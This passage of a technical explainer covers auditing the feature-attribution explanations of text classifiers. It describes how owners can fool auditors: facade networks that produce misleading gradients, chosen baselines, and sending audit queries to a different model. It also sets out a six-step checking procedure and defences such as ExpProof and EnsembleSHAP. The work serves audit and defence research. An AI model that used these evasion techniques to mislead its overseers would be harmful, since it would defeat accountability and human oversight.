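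How much a caller can check depends on the explanation method. If the service returns scores and discloses how it masks words, a caller can recompute SHAP attributions, exactly if the text is short. With Integrated Gradients, the caller can check that the attributions add up to the right total, but an owner can invent numbers that do. Plain gradients are the hardest to check because predictions on text place no mathematical limit on a model's gradients. An invented heat map could be the correct one for another classifier with exactly the same predictions, so a caller cannot prove it was invented, however many predictions they request. A careless owner might still be caught by returning clearly different gradient attributions for the same text at different times, although a model update could also explain the difference.

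### Pooling many people's explanations

Users might be able to check a service's explanations by pooling the decisions and explanations they receive. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) works out how much data this would take. It treats an explanation as a simple classifier that should match the real one within some region around the input. For a gradient, the simple classifier is linear and the region is a small ball. Checking the match requires other inputs from the same region.

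Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that the amount of data an auditor needs grows roughly in proportion to $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the smallest share of the data that falls within any explanation's region. When the data has many dimensions, $\lambda$ can be tiny. In their example, the data lies on three nested spheres, with the middle sphere in one class and the other two in the other class. Any linear explanation around a point on the outer sphere either is wrong on at least a sixth of its region or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. With 20 dimensions, that is one data point in 1.16 billion. They conclude that users without access to the model can never guarantee that its explanations are trustworthy.

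The lower bound concerns worst cases and does not transfer directly to text, because it assumes continuous data and an auditor who receives random inputs. A caller could instead choose texts that differ by one word. The conclusion still holds for text because a gradient is only certain to describe the classifier extremely close to the input, where there may be no other text. The framework behind the bound does not cover SHAP.

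### When the service returns only predictions

If a service returns only predictions, outsiders cannot compute its gradients, so a facade serves no purpose. They have to use query-based methods such as LIME, or take gradients from a surrogate model, which describe the surrogate rather than the hidden classifier. If the surrogate's heat map is darkest on "male", that is a reason to swap the word and query the hidden classifier, whose response is the actual evidence of whether it relies on that word.

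The owner can still interfere with query-based methods by using an innocuous model to respond to LIME's altered texts, as Slack and colleagues did with tabular data. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) point out in *ExpProof* that an owner who keeps the model secret can also switch models for particular inputs or change the model after an audit.

### The argument from opposed interests

An owner can also mislead people without falsifying anything. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, such as debugging, from adversarial ones, such as a dispute over a rejected loan. In debugging, everyone wants the most informative explanation. In the loan dispute, the applicant needs a true explanation to contest the decision or do better next time, but the bank is better off with one that leaves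 nothing to contest. A court could order the bank to give the correct explanation if there were only one. Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no single correct explanation, because every explanation method depends on choices that the bank gets to make.

They demonstrated this on tabular data. For one person in an income dataset, SHAP attributed much of the prediction to the first feature, while DiCE, which looks for changes that would flip the decision, ranked the ninth feature highest. Explanations also depend on the choice of model. On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP's explanations of a shared prediction could be quite different. An owner could train several equally accurate classifiers and keep the one with the most convenient explanations.

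Integrated Gradients makes this even simpler on text. If the baseline contains "male" in the same position as the input, that token does not change along the path, so its attribution is zero however much the classifier relies on the word. The attributions would still pass the completeness check, and the owner could describe the baseline as the same review with the opinion words blanked out, which is a sensible choice for comparing opinion words.

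Bordt and colleagues then consider an examiner who wants to verify the explanations, which requires querying the model. They argue that an examiner who can do this should ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly, for example by comparing outcomes across groups. An examiner with access to the code and training data could rule out a faulty implementation, but could not show that a different reasonable method would have been more correct.

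One reply is that a regulator could prescribe the method, output and baseline in advance. This stops the owner from choosing among explanations, but the owner can still choose among classifiers. Another reply comes from *XAudit* (2022), which reports that explanations considerably reduced the average number of queries an audit needed. However, *XAudit* leaves incorrect explanations to future work, and an auditor has to expect them from an owner with something to hide.

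Explanations still seem to be of some use to an examiner. A heat map that is darkest on "male" goes against the interests of the owner who supplied it, so it deserves to be taken seriously, and the examiner can follow up with a swap test. A heat map that favors the owner deserves much less trust.

### How much access an auditor needs

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need more than the ability to query a model. A finite number of queries cannot cover all possible inputs, and a developer who knows the tests can fix the model's behaviour on them without fixing the underlying fault. Auditors who have the parameters can search for failures far more efficiently, study the model's internal workings and fine-tune it to look for hidden abilities. The paper also recommends "outside-the-box" access to code, documentation,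 training data and the results of internal tests.

Casper and colleagues count gradient-based explanations among the benefits of white-box access. A facade weakens that argument, but white-box access also lets an auditor run every query-based test, so the auditor loses nothing by having it. Outside-the-box access, which includes the training code, may be the best way to catch a facade, because code that rewards attributions on stop words would be much easier to recognise than its effect on millions of parameters.

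Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors need at least black-box access, which lets them query the model. An auditor who sees only the training data, procedure or network design cannot tell what the final model does, because models that share these can behave very differently. Queries give evidence about the model itself without exposing trade secrets. They also work the same way for different kinds of model and can cover situations that have not yet arisen. Cen and Alur add that an AI system's answers under test are guaranteed to match its behaviour in practice, whereas human recruiters may pretend. This is true only if the owner cannot recognise the auditor's queries and send them to a different model.

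Cen and Alur say that black-box access is not always sufficient, so the two papers disagree less than they seem to. They propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the claim being tested determines what evidence the auditor needs. For example, the claim might be that swapping gender words changes a classifier's label in fewer than 1% of texts. If 300 randomly chosen texts show no change, the auditor can accept the claim with 95% confidence, because the chance of that result would be at most $0.99^{300}$, or about 0.049, if the claim were false. This test requires only the classifier's labels. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools to report selection rates by sex and race, which an auditor can also calculate from outputs. But no practical number of queries can show that a classifier has no backdoor, because the trigger could be any rare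 phrase.

### Access without a copy of the model

Companies resist handing over parameters because a leak could let others copy their model. Casper and colleagues describe arrangements that reduce this risk. Auditors could work in a secure room at the company, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear facilities. They could also run any analysis remotely through an API that does not let them copy the parameters. Or they could develop their tests on a mock model and have the company run them on the real one. Contracts and legal penalties for leaks, as in financial auditing, would add protection.

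Even remote access to gradients can put the company at risk, since a few gradients can be enough to copy a small model. Casper and colleagues therefore want a procedure for resolving a company's objections to particular requests.

Remote access also leaves the auditor dependent on numbers from the company's server. If the server accepts embeddings as well as text, the auditor can check the gradients by changing the input slightly and measuring the change in the score. In the two-token example, where the gradient is (2, 0.1), raising $a$ by 0.001 should raise the score by 0.002. A server that passes such checks at many unpredictable points is in effect running a model with those gradients. To return false heat maps and still pass, the owner would have to build something like a facade into the model, which these checks would not expose. An auditor on site can calculate the gradients directly,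 but the facade would still be in the model.

### Cryptographic proof of an explanation

*ExpProof* responds directly to Bordt and colleagues by letting a customer verify an explanation without seeing the model. The owner first publishes a cryptographic commitment, a short string that reveals nothing about the model's parameters but that the owner cannot later match to different ones. For each query, the owner's server then returns a prediction, an explanation and a zero-knowledge proof that it calculated both correctly from the committed parameters. The customer can check this proof without learning the parameters.

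Yadav and colleagues built a proof system for LIME explanations. To stop the owner from picking convenient altered copies of the input, the owner and the customer each contribute a random number, and the sum determines the copies. The owner then has to prove only that LIME's linear model is close to the best possible fit, not every step of fitting it.

Yadav and colleagues tested their proofs on three tabular datasets with 14 to 23 features, using 300 altered copies per explanation. Each proof took at most about a minute and a half to generate and 0.12 seconds to check. The tests did not cover text classifiers or gradient explanations. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units, or only several hundred parameters, while BERT-base has about 110 million. A gradient needs one forward and one backward pass instead of 300 predictions, but that reduction is small compared with the difference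 in model size.

Such a proof rules out invented scores and a secret change of model, but not a facade. If a similar system existed for gradients, a company could commit to the film-review classifier with its facade already inside. A customer who submitted "a solid examination of the male midlife crisis" would receive the label positive, a heat map that is darkest on "a", and a proof. The proof would be valid because the heat map shows the committed model's gradients. A proof also wouldn't help if the company had committed to a baseline that contains "male".

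Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that *ExpProof* cannot stop an owner from training a model to give innocuous explanations. They point to research on proofs of training, which would show that the parameters came from a declared procedure. Someone would still have to judge whether that procedure was acceptable. *ExpProof* does make the network's design public, so the merged BERT's split normalisation could reveal the facade.

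### What EU authorities can inspect

The EU published its AI Act in July 2024 and amended it in 2026. The law already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) describes the amendments as simplifications that keep the main provisions. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, reports that the amendments postponed the requirements for most high-risk uses listed in Annex III to 2 December 2027. Those uses include screening job applicants and assessing creditworthiness, but not ordinary sentiment analysis.

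In the 2024 text, Article 74 gives national market surveillance authorities full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to its training and test data, remotely if appropriate. They can demand source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. Under similar conditions, Annex VII lets notified bodies, the independent organisations that certify some systems, examine the trained model and its parameters. They would need this access to compute gradients. Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models through an API or other technical means, including source code. According to Mills, the enforcement powers over these models start on 2 August 2026. Anyone relying on these articles should check the amended text.

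The Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to undergo independent audits every year. It also lets the European Commission inspect them and demand access to their algorithms, which can include moderation classifiers.

Individuals have weaker rights than authorities. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, but as Bordt and colleagues explain, it was unclear in 2022 what that meant. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation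 of certain high-risk decisions. The organisation that used the system to make the decision must provide the explanation, but the article does not prescribe a method for producing it.

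## How to check an explanation before relying on it

Suppose a company sells a sentiment model and supplies a heat map with every label. The model labels "a solid examination of the male midlife crisis" positive with a probability of 97%, and the map is darkest on "a", "of" and "the". The company may have computed the map badly, the classifier may really rely on these words, or someone may have given the model misleading gradients. Six steps help tell these causes apart. The figures in this example are illustrative unless a source is named.

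A single saliency map that ranks a stop word highest is weak evidence of manipulation. In the film-review experiment by Wang and colleagues, the Gradient method ranked a stop word highest in 13.9% of sentences even before any tampering. Maps of ten reviews are a better check. If nine have a stop word on top, the chance of that many with a model like the untampered one is about one in six million. That rules out bad luck, but the classifier may rely on stop words without having been manipulated.

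| Step | Access needed | Warning sign | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Record the computation | Answers from the company | Missing or shifting details | Whether the answers are true |
| 2. Test completeness | Attributions and two scores; parameters to add steps | A wrong total, or attributions that keep moving | Whether the split between words is right |
| 3. Compare methods | Parameters for gradient methods, class scores for query-based ones | One method favours words that the others ignore | A model built to fool all of them |
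| 4. Remove the top words | Class scores for chosen texts | Top words matter no more than random ones | Whether other words matter as much |
| 5. Reword the text | Labels and attributions for chosen texts | Random synonyms reorder the map | Whether a stable map is faithful |
| 6. Inspect the model | Parameters and the declared design | Unexpected sizes or blocks of zeros | Manipulation that leaves the structure unchanged |

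### Step 1: record how the company made the map

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for anyone who reports attributions. For text, the main items are the model version, which output was differentiated, whether tokens or words were scored, the baseline, the number of steps or samples, the random seed, and any processing before display. Someone who suspects manipulation should also ask who ran the computation. These details can change the attributions. For example, they cite work in which changing the baseline of Integrated Gradients from zeros to the average input reversed the sign of most attributions.

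In the case, the company says it ran the Gradient method itself on version 2.3, differentiated the positive logit, dropped the signs and normalised the scores. Using only the positive logit is a problem because a function added to every logit can distort a single logit's gradient without changing any probability. Normalising also hides how large the gradients are. A better check is the gradient of the difference between the two logits, with signs and without normalisation. The new map is still darkest on the stop words, so if the company's answers are true, an added function is not the cause.

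It also helps to get a checksum of the parameter file, a short code that changes whenever the file does. Otherwise the later steps may test a different model.

### Step 2: test completeness and add steps

The scores in a Gradient map have no expected total to check against, so this step requires Integrated Gradients. The company runs it on the probability with a zero baseline, where the probability is 0.50. The attributions should add up to 0.47, which is the input's probability of 0.97 minus the baseline's 0.50.

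| Steps | "solid" | "a", "of" and "the" | Other tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| 47 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| 131 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| 313 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.47 |

Both the total and the individual attributions have settled by 131 steps. The last three step counts are prime because going from 50 steps to 100, for example, would reuse all 50 old points, and a function whose oscillations line up with the steps could look settled when it is not.

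If the total settles on the wrong value, the software may have left the start and end markers out of the display, or differentiated a different output from the one recorded. If neither explains the gap, the numbers may be invented. When the company supplies everything, a correct total is weaker evidence than it looks. No text has a zero embedding, so an outsider can't get the baseline's score by querying the model. Completeness also doesn't determine how the total is divided among the words.

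### Step 3: compare three kinds of explanation

One way to check an explanation is to run the Gradient method, Integrated Gradients and a query-based method such as occlusion on the same review and compare the results. In this case, the Gradient method gives the three stop words 78% of the attribution, while Integrated Gradients gives them 13% and occlusion gives them 6%.

This can be compared with Wang and colleagues' averages. In their original film-review classifier, stop words received 24.2% of the attribution under the Gradient method and 21.4% under Integrated Gradients. With the facade, the figures were 78.1% and 21.8%. When they also shrank the original classifier's gradients, the figures were 92.4% and 44.0%. A wide gap between the two methods on the same group of words is therefore typical of a facade.

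Explanation methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They advise checking that the methods explain the same output and score the same units before treating a disagreement as real. They also advise first comparing the methods' baselines or ways of removing words, and measuring each method's approximation error against a run that uses more computation.

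Saturation can also make stop words look important without any manipulation. If the score has already levelled off for "solid", its gradient is close to zero, and normalising can make small gradients on stop words look dark. The unnormalised scores from step 1 help distinguish saturation from a facade, because a facade needs large gradients and saturation leaves small ones. In this case, the scores of the three stop words have a combined size of 6.0, compared with a total difference of only 3.4 between the logits. This is evidence against saturation, but a naturally jagged classifier could produce the same numbers.

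The checklist also includes a randomisation test, which replaces the model's weights with random numbers to see whether the saliency map changes. The Gradient method, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients have passed it in published experiments. The test detects methods whose maps don't depend on the model, but it can't detect a facade, because the facade is part of the weights and randomising the weights removes it.

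If all three methods agree, the developer may still have prepared for all three.

### Step 4: remove the top words

This step directly tests whether the map's top-ranked words affect the score most, and it needs no gradients. It compares the change in the score from removing those words with the change from removing the same number of other words. The eight-word review has only 56 sets of three words, so it is practical to test them all. A probability near 100% barely changes even when the logits do, so it is better to convert it to the difference between the logits, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.

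| Words removed | Difference between logits | Probability of positive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 | 97% |
| "a", "of", "the" (top of the Gradient map) | 3.2 | 96% |
| Average over all 56 sets | 2.0 | 88% |
| "solid", "examination", "crisis" (top under Integrated Gradients) | 0.4 | 60% |

The three words that the company's map ranks highest have the smallest effect of any set of three. The classifier does not seem to rely on them, so the map is misleading, whether or not anyone intended that.

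Deletion creates unnatural text, which weakens this test. "Solid examination male midlife crisis" is unlike most reviews in the training data, and a classifier can react to the broken grammar as well as to the missing words. Comparing with other deletions only partly corrects for this, because some deletions do more damage than others. The review still reads naturally without "male" but not without "of". A large drop in the score after deleting "of" would therefore be hard to interpret, but the small drop in this case is easier because the score barely changed despite the broken grammar.

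Replacing words avoids some broken grammar but adds new meanings. Changing "a solid examination" to "a dull examination" tests the effect of adding "dull" as well as removing "solid". The safest approach is to test deletion, masking and substitution with several fluent alternatives separately, and to trust a conclusion that holds under all three.

A small drop can also mislead when any one of several words is enough for the label. Deleting either adjective from "a gripping, hilarious film" may change little because the other remains. Deleting words in groups reveals this, but only if the group contains all the words that can substitute for one another.

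ROAR (remove and retrain) is a more thorough remedy. It removes the top-ranked words from all the data, trains a new model on what is left, and compares its accuracy with that of a model trained after random removal. Because the new model is trained on incomplete inputs, the incomplete test inputs resemble its training data. But ROAR needs the training data and a full training run for each comparison. It also measures how useful the removed words are to a new model, which may differ from how the company's model uses them.

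### Step 5: reword the text

Checking an explanation by rewording the text matters most when the writer could have wanted a misleading map. The "test" is to replace one or two words with random synonyms, discard versions whose label or probability changes noticeably, and compute a map for each of the rest. If the method samples at random, as LIME does, running it several times on the unchanged text first shows how much its maps vary without rewording.

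The choice of similarity measure can determine the result, as Burger and colleagues found with LIME. Evaluators should choose the measure before looking at the maps, and it should match how the maps will be used. Someone who reads only the darkest word should count how often that word changes.

One check is to compare the submitted text's saliency map with the maps for 20 rewordings. If all the maps differ, no single one deserves much weight. If the rewordings give similar maps but the submitted text gives a very different one, someone may have searched for a wording that produces that map. This is an inference from how the attacks work, and an unusual word in a text nobody manipulated could have the same effect.

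An auditor can run a search such as TextExplanationFooler to look for the worst that a determined writer could do, since random rewordings don't show this. The auditor can then compare how much the explanation changes under the search and under random substitution. Such searches can be slow. Burger and colleagues left out a collection of long film reviews because generating the examples would have taken about 125 days on one graphics processor.

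In the case, a stop word ranks highest in the Gradient map for all 20 rewordings. This stability doesn't show that the map is reliable, because a facade trained to highlight stop words does so in any text. Its maps may well be more stable than those of an unmanipulated model.

### Step 6: compare the parameters with the declared design

If the company hands over its parameters and says the model is a fine-tuned BERT-base, the matrix sizes alone can be enough to disprove the claim. The table compares the standard models with a merged model like Wang and colleagues', assuming that the facade has 12 layers with BERT's usual proportions.

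| | BERT-base | Merged with a facade | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers per token | 768 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Layers | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Parameters | 110 million | about 184 million | 335 million |
| File size at 4 bytes per parameter | 0.44 GB | 0.74 GB | 1.34 GB |
| Zeros in each layer's matrices | Almost none | 37.5% | Almost none |

The zeros come from the two blocks that keep the networks separate. When the networks have widths of 768 and 256, these blocks fill $2 \times 0.75 \times 0.25 = 37.5\%$ of each matrix. Developers sometimes set weights to zero to make a model smaller, but those zeros would not normally form two blocks.

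If the company had declared a custom network with 12 layers and a width of 1,024, the sizes would match. It could also have disguised the blocks by shuffling the rows and columns. An auditor could try to undo that by grouping strongly connected rows and columns, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

An auditor who finds a separate block can switch it off by setting its final output weights to zero, which leaves the rest of the network unchanged. In this case, the probability moves from 96.8% to 96.7%, while the stop words' share under the Gradient method falls from 78% to 24%. If this happens across thousands of reviews, the block contributes almost nothing to the predictions but most of the gradient, and it is hard to think of an innocent reason for that. This test follows from the facade's design, but Wang and colleagues don't report trying it.

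A normal structure does not rule out manipulation, because a developer can train the classifier to produce misleading gradients, although Wang and colleagues found that this noticeably lowered accuracy. Altered activation functions would appear in the code or configuration, not in the parameters.

### Why retraining a suspect model settles little

Fine-tuning or distilling a suspect model gives ambiguous evidence, as Wang and colleagues admit. If fine-tuning lowers the stop words' share from 78% to 24%, it may have destroyed a facade, or it may have changed the gradients of an unmanipulated classifier whose gradients were unstable. If the share stays at 78%, a facade may have survived, because ordinary fine-tuning does not penalise large gradients that hardly affect the predicted labels. A distilled model is unlikely to copy a facade because it learns only from the old model's outputs, but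 its heat map explains the new model rather than the old one.

Retraining a classifier changes its attributions even when nobody has tampered with it. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement* (2023) compares RoBERTa classifiers that differ only in their random initial weights, selecting the quarter of features with the highest attention-based attributions for each classifier. With ordinary training, the Jaccard index between two classifiers' selections was between 0.30 and 0.48, so they shared 46 to 65% of these features, compared with the 25% that random selections would share.

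A control group would make the evidence clearer. An auditor could fine-tune several trusted classifiers in the same way and see how much their stop-word shares change. If theirs change by a few points and the suspect classifier's changes by 54, a facade becomes much more likely.

### Training for stable attributions

Other defences work only if the model's owner builds them in. They mainly protect against outsiders who alter the text, since an owner who wants to mislead can leave them out. Baniecki and Biecek describe an open debate about whether it is more effective to repair explanation methods or to change how models learn.

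*DARE* (Ivankay, Rigotti and Frossard, 2023) applies the second approach to medical text. In a patient's review of the antidepressant Zoloft, for example, changing "better or happier" to "better or anything" left the predicted rating and the classifier's full confidence unchanged, but the cosine similarity between the old and new attributions was −0.32.

To prevent this, they adapted a training method called FAR from images to text. For each training text $s$, a search finds a rewording $s_{\mathrm{adv}}$ that increases the classification error, shifts the attributions, or both. The model then learns to lower

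$$(1-\delta)\,\mathcal{L}(s_{\mathrm{adv}}) + \delta\, d\big[A(s_{\mathrm{adv}}),\,A(s)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the classification loss, $d$ the distance between the two sets of attributions $A$, and $\delta$ the weight on stability. The table gives the cosine similarity under Integrated Gradients after an attack.

| Texts | Ordinary training | Adversarial training on labels only | FAR |
|---|---|---|---|
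| Abstracts of cancer research | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Drug reviews | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Hospital discharge summaries | 0.00 | 0.00 | Not reported |

FAR used Integrated Gradients in training, but it also made other explanations more stable. On drug reviews, the similarity for attention weights rose from 0.72 to 0.86. Training on labels alone was less dependable, since by the measure in the table it helped a lot on the abstracts but not at all on the summaries.

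The same kind of search produced both the training rewordings and the test attacks, so a different attack might be more effective. Ivankay and colleagues warn that their tests guarantee no minimum level of robustness and that the computation is a bottleneck for anyone without top-end graphics processors. Stability can also be the wrong goal, because a model whose map is always darkest on "the" would score very well on the second term of the loss. FAR therefore addresses misleading rewordings but not a facade.

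*Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement* presents another training method, which raised the Jaccard index between classifiers with different initial weights to between 0.39 and 0.61. With this method, an explanation depends less on chance differences in training.

### Smoothing and guarantees for images

SmoothGrad defends against small changes to an image, but it barely weakened Wang and colleagues' facade. Noise can also support a mathematical guarantee. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, compute an explanation for many noisy copies of an image and record which pixels rank in the top $K$ per cent each time. If a pixel falls on the same side of the cut-off in more than a share $\tau$ of copies, they certify it. The smoothed result for that pixel then can't change for any alteration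 to the image smaller than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For $\tau = 0.84$, the radius is about equal to $\sigma$. Pixels that switch sides too often get no certificate.

The guarantee covers the smoothed map, not the original. The technique works with any attribution method, and Anani and colleagues tested it with 12 on image classifiers. It would be harder to use on text, because replacing a word moves its embedding a long way. A useful radius would have to reach neighbouring words in the embedding space, and that much noise might leave little of the sentence's meaning. The technique also wouldn't expose a facade, because it certifies "the" as important if the word ranks near the top in almost every noisy copy.

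### EnsembleSHAP

Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, offer a guarantee designed for separate features such as words. It applies to a classifier that decides by vote. The system makes many copies of a text, masks a random selection of words in each, and asks an ordinary classifier for a label each time. The most common label wins. Each vote also shows which words were visible, so the system can calculate attributions from the votes it already has. For a text of $d$ words, word $i$ gets the score

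$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{d}\Pr(\text{a copy votes for the winning label} \mid \text{word } i \text{ is visible}).$$

The scores add up to the winning label's share of the vote. When computed exactly, they rank the words in the same order as Shapley values, which SHAP estimates.

The guarantee covers an attacker who changes a few words to flip the label and hopes the explanation will not highlight them. For a given text and a limit on how many words can change, it gives the minimum number of changed words that will be among the explanation's top-ranked words after any successful attack.

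A 20-word review shows why such a guarantee is possible. With 80% of the words dropped, each copy keeps four. Suppose the classifier labels 60% of the copies showing any given word positive and 40% negative, and an attacker replaces one word to make the majority vote negative. At least a tenth of all copies must switch from positive to negative. Only the fifth of copies that show the replaced word can switch, so at least half of those must. Among them, the negative share rises from 40% to at least 90%. Of the copies that show any other given word, only 3/19, about 16%, also show the replaced word, so their negative share can reach at most 56%. The replaced word must therefore rank first.

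The system has to estimate these shares by sampling. Wang and Jia certify with 10,000 copies at 99% confidence, a figure that covers only sampling error. In the 20-word review, each word would be visible in about 2,000 copies, so its share would be uncertain by about 4 percentage points. With 1,000 copies in total, the uncertainty would be about 11 points.

On text, the certified detection rate rises when the explanation lists more words or the system uses more copies or drops more words, and falls when the attacker can change more words. On one image collection, with 95% of each image dropped, the method guaranteed detection of 96% of altered patches when the attacker could change one patch and 84% when they could change five.

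Wang and Jia also measured detection in actual attacks on text, using 1,000 copies but without a guarantee. When the attack inserted three trigger words, the top five words included 89 to 98% of them, depending on the collection. When it replaced words with synonyms, the top ten included 84% of the replacements in short film-review sentences but only 29% in long film reviews. Attacks on long reviews changed 14 words on average, too many to fit in a list of ten.

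Calculating the attributions took about 0.03 seconds per text, and calculating the guarantee took less than 0.4 seconds, not counting the time for the votes. Certification needs 10,000 runs of the classifier instead of one. The voting classifier was also less accurate. It was right on 79% of 200 film-review sentences, while Wang and colleagues' ordinary BERT reached 92.7% on a different sample from the same collection.

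The guarantee requires the unaltered text. An owner can use it to learn in advance how well the system would expose an attack on a known review, but someone who receives a suspicious review doesn't have the original. The guarantee also covers only attacks that change the label, so it doesn't apply to rewordings like TextExplanationFooler's, which keep the label and change the attributions.

If the sentiment company used a voting system, a facade would be pointless because the scores would come from votes, not gradients. The attack on LIME would also fail, because the same masked copies determine both the label and the explanation. Customers would still have to trust that the company decides by vote, unless it could prove this cryptographically.
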